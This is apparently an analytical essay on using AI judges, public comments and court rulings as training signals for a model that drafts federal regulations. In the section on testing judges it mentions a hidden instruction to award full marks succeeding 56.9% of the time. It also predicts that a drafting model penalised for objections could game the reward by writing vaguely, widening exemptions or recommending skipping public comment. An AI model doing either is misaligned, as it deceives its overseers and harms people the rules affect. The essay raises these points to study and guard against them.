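**Several judges.** Adding judges helps little when they all miss the same thing. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong and Lertprasertphakorn, 2026) compared 26 AI judges with three examiners on essays for the Thai bar exam. The marking rules didn't cover answers that reached the right result but left out the decisive statute. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points, and the third gave 1 or 2. Twenty-two of the AI judges scored in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the third examiner's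 marks.

A missing legal authority can invalidate a regulation, so the strict examiner's view might be better for a drafting model. Adding more AI judges would only have made the lenient view look more certain. *Magis-Bench* (2026) uses four AI judges to mark answers to Brazilian exams for judges, and their rankings agree almost perfectly. But Nagl notes that the benchmark compared the AI judges only with each other, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

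Rao and Callison-Burch found no set of precautions that worked best for every judge. Their software lets a judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion. That option would be useful in drafting, because an expert could then decide those cases, along with any where several judges disagreed.

**Early stopping.** Developers can also stop training when quality peaks, but the training judge's score won't show them when that happens. They need a second measurement, such as regular scores from a stronger judge. In Yang and colleagues' main medical run, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%.

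Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper signal that needs no second judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and developers then calculate

Δ = average of [log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*(*y* | *x*, rubric)]

The first probability is for an answer when the model sees only the question, and the second is for the same answer when it also sees the rubric. The average adjusts for length. Δ is usually negative, and it moves towards zero as the model learns to write answers that meet the rubric without seeing it. In every run, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the outside judges' marks.

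This signal can't reveal a bad rubric. In medicine, with the stronger judge, Δ was still improving when training ended, but the outside judges preferred the untrained model's answers when they judged without the rubric.

### The work left for experts

AI judges could take over most of the marking, but someone still has to write a rubric for each instruction. Nagl reports that experts spent about three hours on each task and its rubric for PLawBench, a Chinese benchmark of practical legal tasks. At that rate, 1,000 drafting instructions would take about 3,000 hours. AI can write a first version, but according to Nagl, AI-written rubrics are usually worse than expert ones. The medical result in *Rubrics as Rewards* is an exception, but the AI there worked from reference answers.

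Experts would also have to test the judge. Nagl suggests giving it answers altered so that their marks should change in a known way. For the leak rule, an expert could take a good draft and delete the legal authority, insert an exemption or add two pages of padding. The first two changes should lower the mark, and the padding should not raise it. Another version could contain a hidden instruction to award full marks. In one set of tests that Nagl cites, such instructions succeeded 56.9% of the time on average.

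Because the drafts change as the model learns, a judge that passes these tests before training also needs checking during it. Experts should mark a fresh sample of drafts at intervals and compare their marks with the judge's. At an hour per draft, marking fifty drafts at each of four points would take 200 hours, a small addition to the time spent writing the rubrics.

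## What do public comments reveal about a draft?

Experts can write a rubric only for the faults they foresee. Public comments come from people the rule will affect, and they sometimes notice faults that everyone at the agency missed. Industry groups, for example, spotted PHMSA's mismatched thresholds for reporting property damage.

Comments also produce something that a lawyer's corrections often lack, which is a written reply. Courts long treated an agency's failure to answer comments as a sign that its rule was arbitrary. About a decade ago, as Levin (2025) explains, the Supreme Court described answering them as a duty under the Administrative Procedure Act itself. Agencies therefore leave a trail for many disputed provisions. An invented one for the leak rule could look like this:

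| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Proposed rule | An operator must report a leak within 24 hours. |
| Comment | We can't report a leak before we find it. |
| Agency's reply | We agree. The period should begin at discovery. |
| Final rule | An operator must report a leak within 24 hours after discovering it. |

A model could learn to write the revision or the reply from the proposed provision and the comment. It could also learn to predict the comment from the provision alone, which would let an official see the objection before publishing anything.

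### How DOCKET links comments to provisions

Real records are much messier, because one letter may discuss ten provisions and one paragraph of a preamble may answer hundreds of letters. Spangher and colleagues built the DOCKET dataset to sort out these connections. It holds 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies, 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final ones.

Language models split the comments into 13.6 million claims and the agencies' replies into about 95,000 responses. A search program and small trained models then narrowed the possible matches. From these, GPT-5-mini accepted about 1 million links between a claim and a proposed provision, 494,000 between a claim and a final provision, and 206,000 between a response and a comment.

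The links cover far fewer than 42.3 million comments because the researchers have not yet run the full linking process on comments to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and four other agencies. The FCC alone received 30.6 million of the 42.3 million, including about 25 million in a 2017 dispute over net neutrality. Without those five agencies, about 8.3 million comments with readable text remain.

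The net neutrality case provided a good test because the FCC, unusually, cited individual comments by number. DOCKET's process found 88% of about 1,200 known links. On a smaller set of known links, GPT-5-mini at first recognized only 67%, because it tended to miss a match when the two passages took opposite sides. This rose to 96% once the prompt specified that disagreeing with a point still counts as addressing it.

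The paper's main text reports hand checks of 50 labels for each of eleven steps, but its appendix describes ten or fewer per step. One person did the checking and agreed with the model on 97 of the 102 labels that could be decided. That person could see the model's answers, which makes agreement more likely.

To find out how often agencies adopt commenters' wording, the researchers had GPT-5-mini classify 1,000 linked pairs of comments and final provisions:

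| What the agency did | Provisions it modified | Provisions it added |
|---|---|---|
| Used the comment's wording | 10.8% | 26% |
| Met the concern in its own words | 11.8% | 32% |

A blind human check confirmed 80% of the cases classified as adopted wording, and also found shared wording in most of the cases that GPT-5-mini had classified differently. These percentages cover only comments linked to a provision that changed, so they don't show that agencies copy from one in ten of all comments.

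Copied wording can also be a poor guide to whether commenters got what they asked for. In one of the researchers' strongest examples, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed a restricted area for aircraft. A commenter argued that a temporary restriction would be better because the area would be active on fewer than 36 days a year. The final rule kept the restricted area and limited its use to "no more than 36 days per year".

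### Do comments cause the changes?

In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) studied 70,075 comments from 2010 to 2022 on Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules. They extracted 12,243 proposed provisions from 29 rulemakings and compared each with the final rule.

The EPA revised 69.0% of the provisions that five or more commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of the rest. But a controversial rule may attract many comments and also change a lot for other reasons. When Fan and Yao compared provisions within the same rulemaking, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 2.87. The effect could therefore be large or nonexistent.

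Commenters addressed only 684 of the provisions, yet the EPA revised about 6,300. Even if it had revised all 684, about nine in ten revisions would be to provisions that drew no comment. Fan and Yao did not measure how many comments their software missed, so the real share of revisions without comments could be lower. They suggest that White House review, the agency's own technical work, legal deadlines and the threat of lawsuits drive most of the changes. Developers who trained a model on proposed and final rules would teach it the effects of all these pressures at once.

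Support or opposition from commenters made no clear difference to whether the EPA revised a provision. It revised 62.3% of the provisions with at least one opponent and 68.3% of those with at least one supporter. The effect of heavy comment seemed to change over time. In rules proposed from 2010 to 2012, the EPA revised heavily discussed provisions much more often than others (87% against 52%). In rules from 2019 to 2022, it revised them less often (17% against 35%), although only 12 provisions in that period were heavily discussed. A pattern that a model learns from one administration's rules might therefore not hold under the next.

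Revisions are also hard to measure. Fan and Yao first used software that compares how similar two texts are. Among 116 heavily discussed provisions, it classified 58 changes as editorial. Human readers, who asked whether a company would have to behave differently, classified only 15 that way. Changing "24 hours" to "72 hours" in the leak rule would leave the text almost identical but give operators three times as long to report.

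The two studies differ even on how often agencies drop a provision. In DOCKET, 43% of proposed provisions have no counterpart in the final rule, compared with under 2% in the EPA audit. The studies cover different agencies and years, but a gap this large probably comes mostly from different ways of matching provisions.

### Why a revision may not be an improvement

Sometimes a comment clearly causes a change. After companies objected to the valve rule, PHMSA raised its cost estimate and exempted some gathering lines. A dataset would record the comments behind both changes as successes. The higher estimate probably made the preamble more accurate, but whether the exemption made the rule better depends on how much safety someone would give up to save money.

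A refusal doesn't prove that a comment was weak, either, since a court later removed the gathering lines that PHMSA had refused to exempt.

*When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Agencies made changes more than half the time when a comment only asked for clearer language, and significantly less often when it asked for a change of substance. Developers could start with the clarifications, which may make the best training data because an expert can usually confirm that new wording is clearer without having to agree with the policy. Developers would still need to check these revisions, because wording from a trade association may favor its members in ways the official didn't notice.

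The length of an agency's reply would be a poor substitute for expert judgement. In the same study, agencies gave their most detailed replies to objections about a rule's legal basis, but rarely changed the policy in response. Fan and Yao also describe research by Love on 854 federal rules, which found that agencies made no matching change to the rule about two-thirds of the times they cited a comment.

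A lack of comments is even harder to interpret, because a provision that drew none may be sound, or the people it affects may never have heard of it. Some rules now get little or no comment because the agency limits the opportunity. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) describes broad efforts to curtail public participation as the administration seeks quick deregulation. If developers treated a lack of comments as approval, they would reward the rules that the public had the least chance to criticize.

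### Who comments, and who pays

Spangher and colleagues used a language model to sort commenters into seven groups and to label each group's concerns:

| Group | Comments | Most common concern |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 7.7 million | Environment (35%) |
| Advocacy groups | 287,000 | Environment (44%) |
| Industry | 164,000 | Costs and jobs (63%) |
| Expert organizations | 95,000 | Health (29%) |
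| Government bodies | 50,000 | Environment (23%) |
| Labor unions | 5,500 | Safety (39%) |
| Law firms | 4,000 | Legal authority (67%) |

Industry sent about 30 comments for every one from a labor union. A random sample used to train a model would contain a great deal about compliance costs and little about workers' injuries. Developers could give unions more weight, but that would be a political choice about whose views matter.

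The largest group of commenters may not be the most influential. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which individuals mostly sent mass comments with little new information, while organized interests sent enormous submissions that seemed aimed at "packing the record" for a later lawsuit. An older study by Yackee and Yackee, which Fan and Yao summarize, found that only business commenters influenced the content of final rules.

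Other evidence is less discouraging. *Why Comment?* (Kinnard 2026) examined comments from members of Congress on rules proposed by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The agency responded more to high-quality comments than to powerful members, but Kinnard measured response by citations, which often come without any change to the rule. Fan and Yao's comparison of organizations and individuals is inconclusive because they had to guess from comment titles which commenters were organizations. When they used a stricter method, only 4 of 111 heavily discussed provisions had mostly organizational commenters.

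Corporate donations can also make one interest look like several. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) linked grants from large companies' foundations to comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016. In the year after a gift, a nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as its donor. Its comments were also closer in content to the donor's than those of other nonprofits. When a recent grantee had commented too, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comment.

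Bertrand and colleagues suggest that companies may be buying comments, or may be giving money to groups that already agree with them. A company's and a nonprofit's comments were more alike just after a gift than at other times, which gives some support to the first explanation. But a company could time its gifts for when the two agree. Either way, an official who doesn't know about the money will overestimate how independent the support is.

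A reward that counted how many groups had raised a point would have the same flaw. Tax filings list foundation grants above $5,000, so developers could use them to flag some of these pairs. But developers would miss gifts that companies make directly, which Bertrand and colleagues could not trace.

### Mass campaigns and AI-written comments

Organized campaigns can dominate any count of comments. In 2017, about 98,000 people sent nearly the same text to a review of national monuments. To correct for this, Spangher and colleagues group near-identical comments and count each group once. In a set of 10.8 million comments, 424 groups contained a fifth of the total. When Fan and Yao tried a similar correction, the gap between heavily discussed EPA provisions and the rest widened from 17.5 to 21.0 percentage points, so form letters don't seem to explain their result.

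DOCKET can group letters only when their wording is similar. AI can write thousands of letters that make the same point in different words, and DOCKET would count each as a separate comment. DOCKET also doesn't flag text that a language model may have written.

In June 2025, the board of Southern California's air quality agency voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas heaters after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules?* A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology, found that the comments came through CiviClick, which sells an AI-powered advocacy platform. Planning Magazine writes only that an AI platform "may have helped generate" them.

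An AI-written comment can be genuine, since a person may ask for help and agree with every word. The more serious allegation is that some of the named senders never took part. CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI* (2026) reports that when the agency's staff contacted a sample of them, at least three said they had not written the message or did not know about it. That account comes from the campaigners' side, and three cases are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 were false. But a developer who used these comments as feedback couldn't tell which ones to keep.

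Agencies increasingly use AI to read comments as well. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether a commenter supports a rule, and that the Department of Transportation uses it to sort comments and detect their sentiment.

Models can tell whether a comment supports or opposes a draft more easily than they can identify the comment's themes. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) compared how four models read 1,260 comments on which foods shops must stock to accept federal food benefits. All four identified the commenter's side correctly about 93% to 96% of the time. But GPT-5.4 sorted the comments into 237 themes on average, while Mistral-Medium used 137, and the models' lists of themes barely overlapped. Some of the difference was only vocabulary, but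 a human reader who saw the models' labels often changed an answer to something none of the models had suggested. If developers turned themes into a reward, the result could depend on which model sorted the comments.

### Can a model stand in for the public?

The public will never comment on most of the drafts that a model writes in training, so developers could ask a second model to predict the comments. Spangher and colleagues' DOCKETBench tests how realistic such predictions are, using 558 sets of rulemaking documents and 43,371 claims from real comments.

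The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 from OpenAI, and Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta. Each model read a proposal's provisions and wrote the claims it expected the public to make. GPT-4o-mini then compared each claim with the most similar real ones. Newer models may do better.

In most set-ups, between 18% and 30% of a model's claims matched something a person had written, and the highest figure was 32.5%. Most of the other claims made a new point about a subject that people had raised. Some of those points could be valid objections that the public missed, but the benchmark can't identify them because it measures only resemblance to real comments.

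The models were also poor at predicting where the trouble would be. They commented on 78% to 99% of the provisions, while people commented on 46% and concentrated on a few. The researchers compared the kinds of argument in detail only for GPT-5-mini:

| Share of claims | GPT-5-mini | People |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose the proposal | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Ask for a modification | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Argue about procedure | 60.3% | 15.7% |
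| Appeal to values such as fairness | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Draw on personal experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

An official who relied on GPT-5-mini would expect requests for clearer procedures and be surprised by the people who wanted the rule withdrawn.

The researchers also looked at points on which a model and a real commenter took either the same position or opposite ones. In eight of ten set-ups, the model agreed with labor unions less often than with any other group. Agreement with unions ranged from 26% for Llama-3.3-70B to 61% for GPT-5, which agreed with advocacy groups almost as rarely. This design can't distinguish a model's bias from the unpopularity of a group's demands, so broader tests of political lean need a different one.

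In the human comparison, the paper's text says people also agreed with unions least, but its summary table puts advocacy groups lowest, at 71%. Unions had 67% agreement in the full results, but from only six pairs of claims, which is far too few to rank any group. The table leaves out groups with fewer than ten pairs.

In a separate test on comments from other rules at the same agency, people agreed with unions 14% of the time and with other groups 23% to 36% of the time. The appendix concludes from this that the models are no more opposed to unions than other commenters are, which contradicts the main text. The evidence is firmer that models overlook what unions talk about. Three-quarters of the unions' claims in the benchmark concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models'.

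Telling a model to write as a union member changed its stance, but made its claims hardly more likely to match those of real unions. Giving GPT-5 facts from comments on other rules worked better, raising the share of its claims that matched from 18.1% to 24.7%. The models seem to lack information about each group's concerns, so developers would probably gain more from interviewing pipeline workers than from writing a longer prompt.

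### What a model would learn from avoiding objections

Suppose developers trained a drafting model on the leak rule and took away one point for each objection, from real or simulated commenters. With invented numbers, three versions of the deadline might score as follows:

| Deadline | Objections from companies | Objections from safety groups | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
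| Within 24 hours | 11 | 3 | −14 | −3 |
| Within 72 hours | 3 | 9 | −12 | −1 |
| As soon as practicable | 2 | 5 | −7 | +4 |

Training would make the vague version more likely, because each side can hope its own reading will prevail. Operators and inspectors would argue about what "practicable" means later, when the dispute could no longer affect the reward.

Besides writing vaguely, a model could avoid objections by raising the exemption from 50 miles of pipeline to 500. Many companies would then have no reason to comment, and people who live near their pipelines might never hear about the change. The model could also leave a cost estimate out of the proposal, since nobody can dispute a figure they haven't seen. If it advised on procedure too, its most effective way to avoid objections would be to recommend skipping the comment period.

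Training on simulated comments could have different effects. A critic like GPT-5-mini, whose comments mostly request clearer procedures, might push the drafting model to add more definitions and paperwork. The drafting model would be penalized very little for leaving out a protection for workers, because the critic's comments would rarely mention the omission. None of these studies trained a drafting model on comments, so these are predictions based on the arithmetic and the critics' known tendencies.

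Developers could remove much of the incentive by choosing the objections in advance. They could take real comments on past proposals, count each campaign once, and ask the model to write the agency's replies. An expert would then mark whether each reply describes the objection fairly and answers it with accurate reasons. The model could not raise its score by making the rule vaguer, and a reply that defended the 24-hour limit well would score as high as one that gave it up.

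## What do later lawsuits and results reveal about a draft?

An agency's reply to a comment can satisfy an expert reviewer and still fail in court. A ruling seems to be stronger evidence than one lawyer's grade, because judges are independent of the agency and publish their reasons. But courts never rule on most regulations, and many rulings depend on something other than the draft.

### What a court decides

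People who sue over a regulation usually attack the agency's authority, its procedure or its explanation. The leak rule could face all three objections:

| Question for the court | Possible objection | What the answer reveals about the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Does a statute allow the rule? | The statute doesn't cover some of the pipelines in the rule | A drafting fault if the official never asked for that scope, otherwise a risk the official chose to take |
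| Did the agency follow the required procedure? | The agency published its cost estimate too late for comment | Usually little, because the dispute is about what the agency did |
| Did the agency explain its decision? | The preamble gives no reason for the 50-mile exemption | A good deal, because the court reads the preamble |

A court can set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, quote the Supreme Court's test, under which a rule fails if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, contradicted its own evidence or gave an implausible reason. Courts judge the reasons the agency gave at the time. Phillips and Moffa (2026), in *Regulatory History and Judicial Review*, blame judge-made doctrines for the ballooning length of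 preambles.

Some rulings would make good lessons for a drafting model. *Word Limited* (Moffa, 2020) describes a 2002 EPA air pollution rule that let plant operators skip keeping records of some changes if they decided for themselves that the changes didn't require a permit. A federal appeals court found this arbitrary because the EPA had not explained how it could enforce the permit rules without the records. A model could learn from that ruling to give a reason for every exemption and explain how inspectors will enforce the rules despite it.

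The valve rule would be a worse training example. The court removed gathering lines from the rule because PHMSA had published its cost analysis too late, but the rule text before and after the ruling shows only a new exemption. A model trained on that text might learn to exempt gathering lines instead of learning to publish the analysis with the proposal. If developers labeled the whole rule a loss, they would also penalize the provisions that the court left in force.

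### What Loper Bright changed

From 1984, courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable, a doctrine called Chevron deference. The Supreme Court overruled that doctrine in *Loper Bright* (2024) and told courts to find the best reading themselves. Courts still defer to agencies on policy and facts, according to *Loper Bright in Action* (2025), an outline from OCWR, the office that handles workplace rights in Congress.

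Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, examined 91 decisions from the first 14 months for the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group. Courts accepted the agency's reading in 57% of them, compared with more than 70% in studies of the Chevron period. The result depended heavily on how the court approached the statute:

| How the court resolved the question | Cases | Agency wins |
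|---|---|---|
| An earlier ruling had already settled it | 5 | 5 |
| The statute was clear | 19 | 4 |
| Congress had left the choice to the agency | 18 | 16 |
| The court chose the best reading itself | 49 | 27 |

If the statute requires the agency to set "appropriate" reporting limits, the drafter should quote that word in the preamble and explain how the agency used its discretion. But better wording can't save a rule that the statute clearly forbids, so a court loss for that reason is stronger evidence of a problem with the official's plan than with the model's draft.

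People disagree about the fall in agencies' win rate. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) presents it as the decision's intended result. A Justice Department lawyer quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright has not yet led to an anti-reg tsunami* said that win rates had stayed "pretty consistent".

Longer-run evidence suggests that the formal doctrine may matter less than lawyers assume. In *Deference Realities*, Stiglitz (2026) used language models to help classify the outcomes in a collection of about 500,000 published cases going back to 1875. Agencies did not consistently win more often in periods when courts were supposed to defer to them. Stiglitz warns that agencies may adopt bolder readings when they expect deference, which could keep the win rate steady even if the doctrine matters. A developer therefore can't assume that older rulings still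 apply, because a bold reading that a court upheld in 2010 might lose today.

### How many rules get a ruling, and how they fare

About 26% of EPA rules ended up in court, according to a count by Coglianese that Moffa cites, and only 29% of the petitions led to a decision by an appeals court. For decades, scholars repeated a claim that the share was 80%. Coglianese's later *Litigating EPA Rules* (2020) traces that claim to a hunch of William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the agency.

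*Analyzing Major Rules in the Courts*, by Dimenstein, Goodson and Szeto, covers 1,870 major rules (broadly, those with large economic effects) from 1996 to the end of the first Trump administration. Opponents challenged 397 of them, and courts issued at least one opinion on 320, or 17% of the total. Just under half of those 320 survived intact. The challenge rate rose from about 17% for the Clinton administration's rules to 28% for the first Trump administration's, while the share surviving intact fell from 63% to 31%.

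The results also depend on how researchers count rules that courts sent back for more work without striking anything down. EPA rules survived intact 36% of the time, but the figure rises to 62% if it includes those rules. A developer would have to decide whether such a rule counts as a success before using the outcome as a label.

Over the whole period, judges appointed by Republican and Democratic presidents upheld major rules equally often, but that average can hide each group's preference for its own side's rules. The ABA Journal's *Trump administration wins only 36% of time before GOP-appointed judges* reports that the first Trump administration won 36% of challenges before Republican-appointed judges and 17% before all judges. Four earlier presidents had won 68% to 84% before judges aligned with them. The article reports research by Davis Noll, whose *Tired of Winning* gives an overall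 win rate of 23%, against about 70% for earlier administrations. It also finds that agencies consistently exceeded their statutes and skipped required procedures, so better wording would not have saved many of those rules.

A first ruling may also be reversed on appeal. *In First Year, Trump Lost Most Cases But Often Won Appeals* (Bayles, 2026) reviewed more than 400 lawsuits of all kinds from the first year of Trump's second term. The administration lost nearly twice as often as it won, but did better when it appealed.

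Court challenges take time. In the year to September 2025, the median appeal against a federal agency took 13.7 months from filing to final decision, and 17.1 months in the D.C. Circuit, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-4C*. Some challenges start in a lower court. For ordinary civil cases that went on to an appeal, U.S. Courts' *Table B-4A* gives a median of 30.4 months from the first filing. These figures include many disputes unrelated to regulations and exclude the years an agency spends on the rule beforehand.

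An old rule that nobody has challenged may still face a lawsuit. The Congressional Research Service's *Corner Post and the Statute of Limitations for Administrative Procedure Act Claims* (2024) explains that, under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, the six-year limit for suing starts when the rule injures the plaintiff. A company that entered the pipeline business in 2040 could challenge a leak rule from 2027.

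### Why challenged rules are not a random sample

Lawsuits cost money, so people sue over rules that matter to them. *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk* (Carrigan, Ellig and Xie, 2024) describes interviews with 25 senior federal economists and other officials. Most said the chance of a lawsuit depends on how costly and controversial a rule is, and hardly at all on the quality of its economic analysis. That would help explain why opponents challenged 76% of the EPA's major rules but only 18% of those from the Department of Health and Human Services.

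Opponents also prefer cases they can win. Early in the first Trump administration, *Trump's deregulatory efforts keep losing in court*, from Brookings, counted one win for the administration in 19 cases, but the administration had pursued at least 143 significant deregulatory actions. If challengers had picked the weakest targets, the 5% win rate would make the other rules look worse than they were.

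Some bad rules are never challenged in court because nobody with enough money objects. In *Revisiting the impact of judicial review on agency rulemakings*, Wagner (2012) studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution and found that courts had reviewed only 8% of them. Public interest groups won nearly every case they brought, which suggests they might have won more cases if they had brought more. Companies and officials had worked out most of the rules without input from anyone else. A developer who treated the unchallenged rules as good examples would train a model on drafts that only one side had examined.

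Challengers can also choose the court, and at times the judge, most likely to be hostile to the agency (Mead, 2025). More than half of the challenges to the Clinton administration's major rules began in the D.C. Circuit. By the Biden administration, almost 40% began in the Fifth Circuit or one of its district courts. The same draft could therefore get a different label depending on where someone sued.

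### How little is left for training

Some invented figures show how quickly the evidence runs out. Assume that agencies issue 1,000 rules, that 5% reach a judgment and that 40% of those judgments turn on drafting:

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 20 usable results

The 5% is lower than the 17% for major rules because most rules are routine. The 40% is a guess, since none of these studies measured it. If courts upheld 10 of the 20 rules, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%, so the results would be almost useless for comparing two drafting models. They would also arrive years after developers had replaced both models.

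Older rulings would help somewhat. Leahey counted 234 final rules in October 2026, and on the same assumptions, 20 years at that pace would produce about 1,100 usable results. That is enough for a modest test, although many of the rulings would apply law that has since changed. Reinforcement learning needs far more. The medical model described earlier wrote about a million answers in training, and no court would rule on a practice draft.

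### Nobody knows which rules AI wrote

Developers would need to know which rules AI helped write to find out whether those rules do better or worse in court. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues that people outside the agency generally can't tell. Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) explains that a litigant who wants to challenge improper use of AI must first identify a rule that AI helped write. But agencies don't acknowledge using AI in particular rulemakings, and AI-written text can pass for human writing.

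Courts may not fill the gap, because they normally apply a presumption of regularity. *When Government Gets It Right* (Kranz, 2025) describes this as the assumption that the government follows the rules and tells the truth. Dooling argues that this trust might have been acceptable when people could reasonably assume that agencies controlled the writing of their rules. Contractors had already weakened that assumption, and Dooling thinks AI undermines it completely.

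Missing labels for AI-drafted regulations would also hide a difference in quality. Suppose courts rule on 100 regulations, 20 of them drafted by AI, and strike down 40% of the human-written ones and 60% of the AI-written ones. That makes 32 + 12 = 44 losses. Without AI there would have been about 40, and nobody would notice four extra losses amid the usual variation. With the labels, a developer could at least see that courts struck down 12 of the 20 AI-written rules and 32 of the 80 human-written ones, and start to investigate why.

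A developer can train a model on a rule and a court's ruling on it without knowing who wrote the rule. But a developer who wants examples of expert human drafting could collect another model's work by mistake. Agencies could help by disclosing which rules they used AI to draft. If they wait, they may no longer have the records to do so, given how soon the Department of Transportation deletes its prompts.

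### Can AI-written reasons be the agency's own?

An agency must give its reasons for a regulation. If a court learned that AI had written the preamble, it would face the question of whether signing a model's reasons is enough. No statute answers this directly, and lawyers disagree.

Ascher and Lewis argue that it isn't. Under the APA, an agency may act only after considering the material before it, which they read as requiring people to do some of the thinking. They compare a language model to the mathematical models that agencies already use, whose methods and assumptions an agency must explain and defend. By the same logic, an agency would have to explain how it chose and prompted the language model, and why it trusted the output. They doubt that DOGE's plan would pass, because it allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal and 0.01 seconds for each public comment.

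They also raise the problem of a closed mind. An official who will not change position whatever the evidence can be disqualified, although they know of no case that has met this demanding standard. A closed mind could be easier to show in a model, because the model's instructions might prevent it from ever conceding that a comment was right.

Jones and Ünel, however, expect courts to judge the final rule on its face. If the preamble weighs the evidence and answers the significant comments, they think a court is unlikely to ask how AI was used unless something makes it suspicious. Contractors already summarize comments for agencies, and officials have always signed documents that other people wrote. But Jones and Ünel add that learning about the AI could tip the decision against the agency if a judge already doubts its reasons.

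The disagreement is over whether a rule's legality depends on the written reasons or on the thinking behind them. For most of the APA's history this made little practical difference, because someone had to read thousands of comments to answer them in detail. A post on the blog Notice & Comment argues that with AI, an agency could appear to comply perfectly when no one there had read even the best comments in full. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute raised a related problem at a panel reported by Government Executive, saying that a court may be unable to trace how a model got from the evidence to its conclusion.

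Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, calls the legal argument against rubber-stamping reasonable but untested. If courts accept it, their rulings will become a less reliable guide to a draft's quality for developers, because an excellent draft could lose in court if an official approved it without reading it.

### Corrections, amendments and results

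Some of the other evidence that arrives after a rule takes effect is easier to use than a ruling. Corrections are probably the best for teaching wording, although agencies correct only the mistakes somebody notices. When PHMSA removed the stray comma from the valve rule, it didn't change the policy, so the texts before and after form a pair that differs only in drafting.

Amendments are harder to interpret because, like committees' changes to bills, they mix repairs with new policy. Politics may cause fewer reversals than people assume, at least for rules that have survived a lawsuit. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash* describes a study of D.C. Circuit decisions from 2004 to 2024, which found that agencies rarely reversed a reading of a statute once the court had upheld it under Chevron. But a rule that is never amended isn't necessarily sound. Wagner found that after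 courts struck down EPA rules on toxic air pollution, the agency mostly did not issue revised versions, which would leave a developer with a failed draft but no corrected one to pair it with.

Enforcement disputes can expose ambiguity that reviewers missed. An operator who reports a leak late and claims that the 24 hours began when engineers confirmed its size may be making an excuse, but if ten unrelated operators make the same mistake, the wording is probably at fault. An agency with few inspectors would find fewer of these disputes, so a low count could mean clear drafting or weak enforcement.

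Agencies can also compare a rule's actual costs and benefits with their forecasts. Estimates can change substantially even before a rule takes effect. PHMSA nearly doubled its cost estimate for the valve rule after companies objected. A review some years later would show whether the second estimate was more accurate than the first.

To learn anything about drafting from such a review, developers would have to break the error into parts. Take an invented forecast for the leak rule:

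| | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a year | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Cost of each report | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Total cost | $2 million | $3 million |

Reporting leaks cost 50% more in total than the agency had predicted, even though each report cost half as much as predicted, because operators sent three times as many reports as expected. The drafter should learn from this if the rule defined "leak" too loosely, but the text doesn't need fixing if the extra reports came from a harsh winter that cracked more pipes.

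The benefits need the same review. Suppose the agency expected the reports to prevent $4 million of damage a year, but they prevented only $2.5 million. The rule would have lost $500,000 instead of gaining the predicted $2 million, but the wording, the engineering estimates or the inspectors who received the reports could be at fault. Forecasts can't replace these reviews. Moffa found that longer EPA rules had higher net benefits, but the figures were the EPA's own estimates.

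### Predicting the ruling early

Real rulings come too late to use in training, so developers could train a second model to predict what a court would do with a draft. It could make a prediction for every draft in a training run, each in seconds.

Such a predictor could look accurate without learning anything about drafting. Of the first Trump administration's litigated major rules, 31% survived intact, so a program that always predicted at least a partial loss would have been right 69% of the time. For the Clinton administration's rules, always predicting survival would have been right 63% of the time. A useful predictor would have to beat guesses based on the president, the agency and the court when tested on rulings issued after its training data ended. If developers held back 64 of the 320 rulings for that test, the measured accuracy would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage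 points.

Simple features of the text don't seem to help much in predicting whether a rule will survive in court. Moffa tested whether longer explanations protect a rule, using 131 EPA rules that courts had reviewed for arbitrariness. The rules that lost averaged 64 pages and those that won averaged 52, but length explained only about 1% of the variation in outcomes. Adding 50 pages of justification to every preamble would give everyone more to read, with no sign that it would help the agency in court.

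The quality of the analysis may matter more. Carrigan and colleagues examined 126 costly rules proposed between 2008 and 2013, using trained evaluators' scores from 0 to 20 for the economic analysis behind each rule. Courts overturned at least part of 23 of the rules. When the agency had explained how it used the analysis, a better analysis went with a lower risk of losing in court. Relying openly on a poor analysis went with a higher risk, perhaps because the court then looked at it more closely. When the agency had not explained how it used the analysis, quality made no difference.

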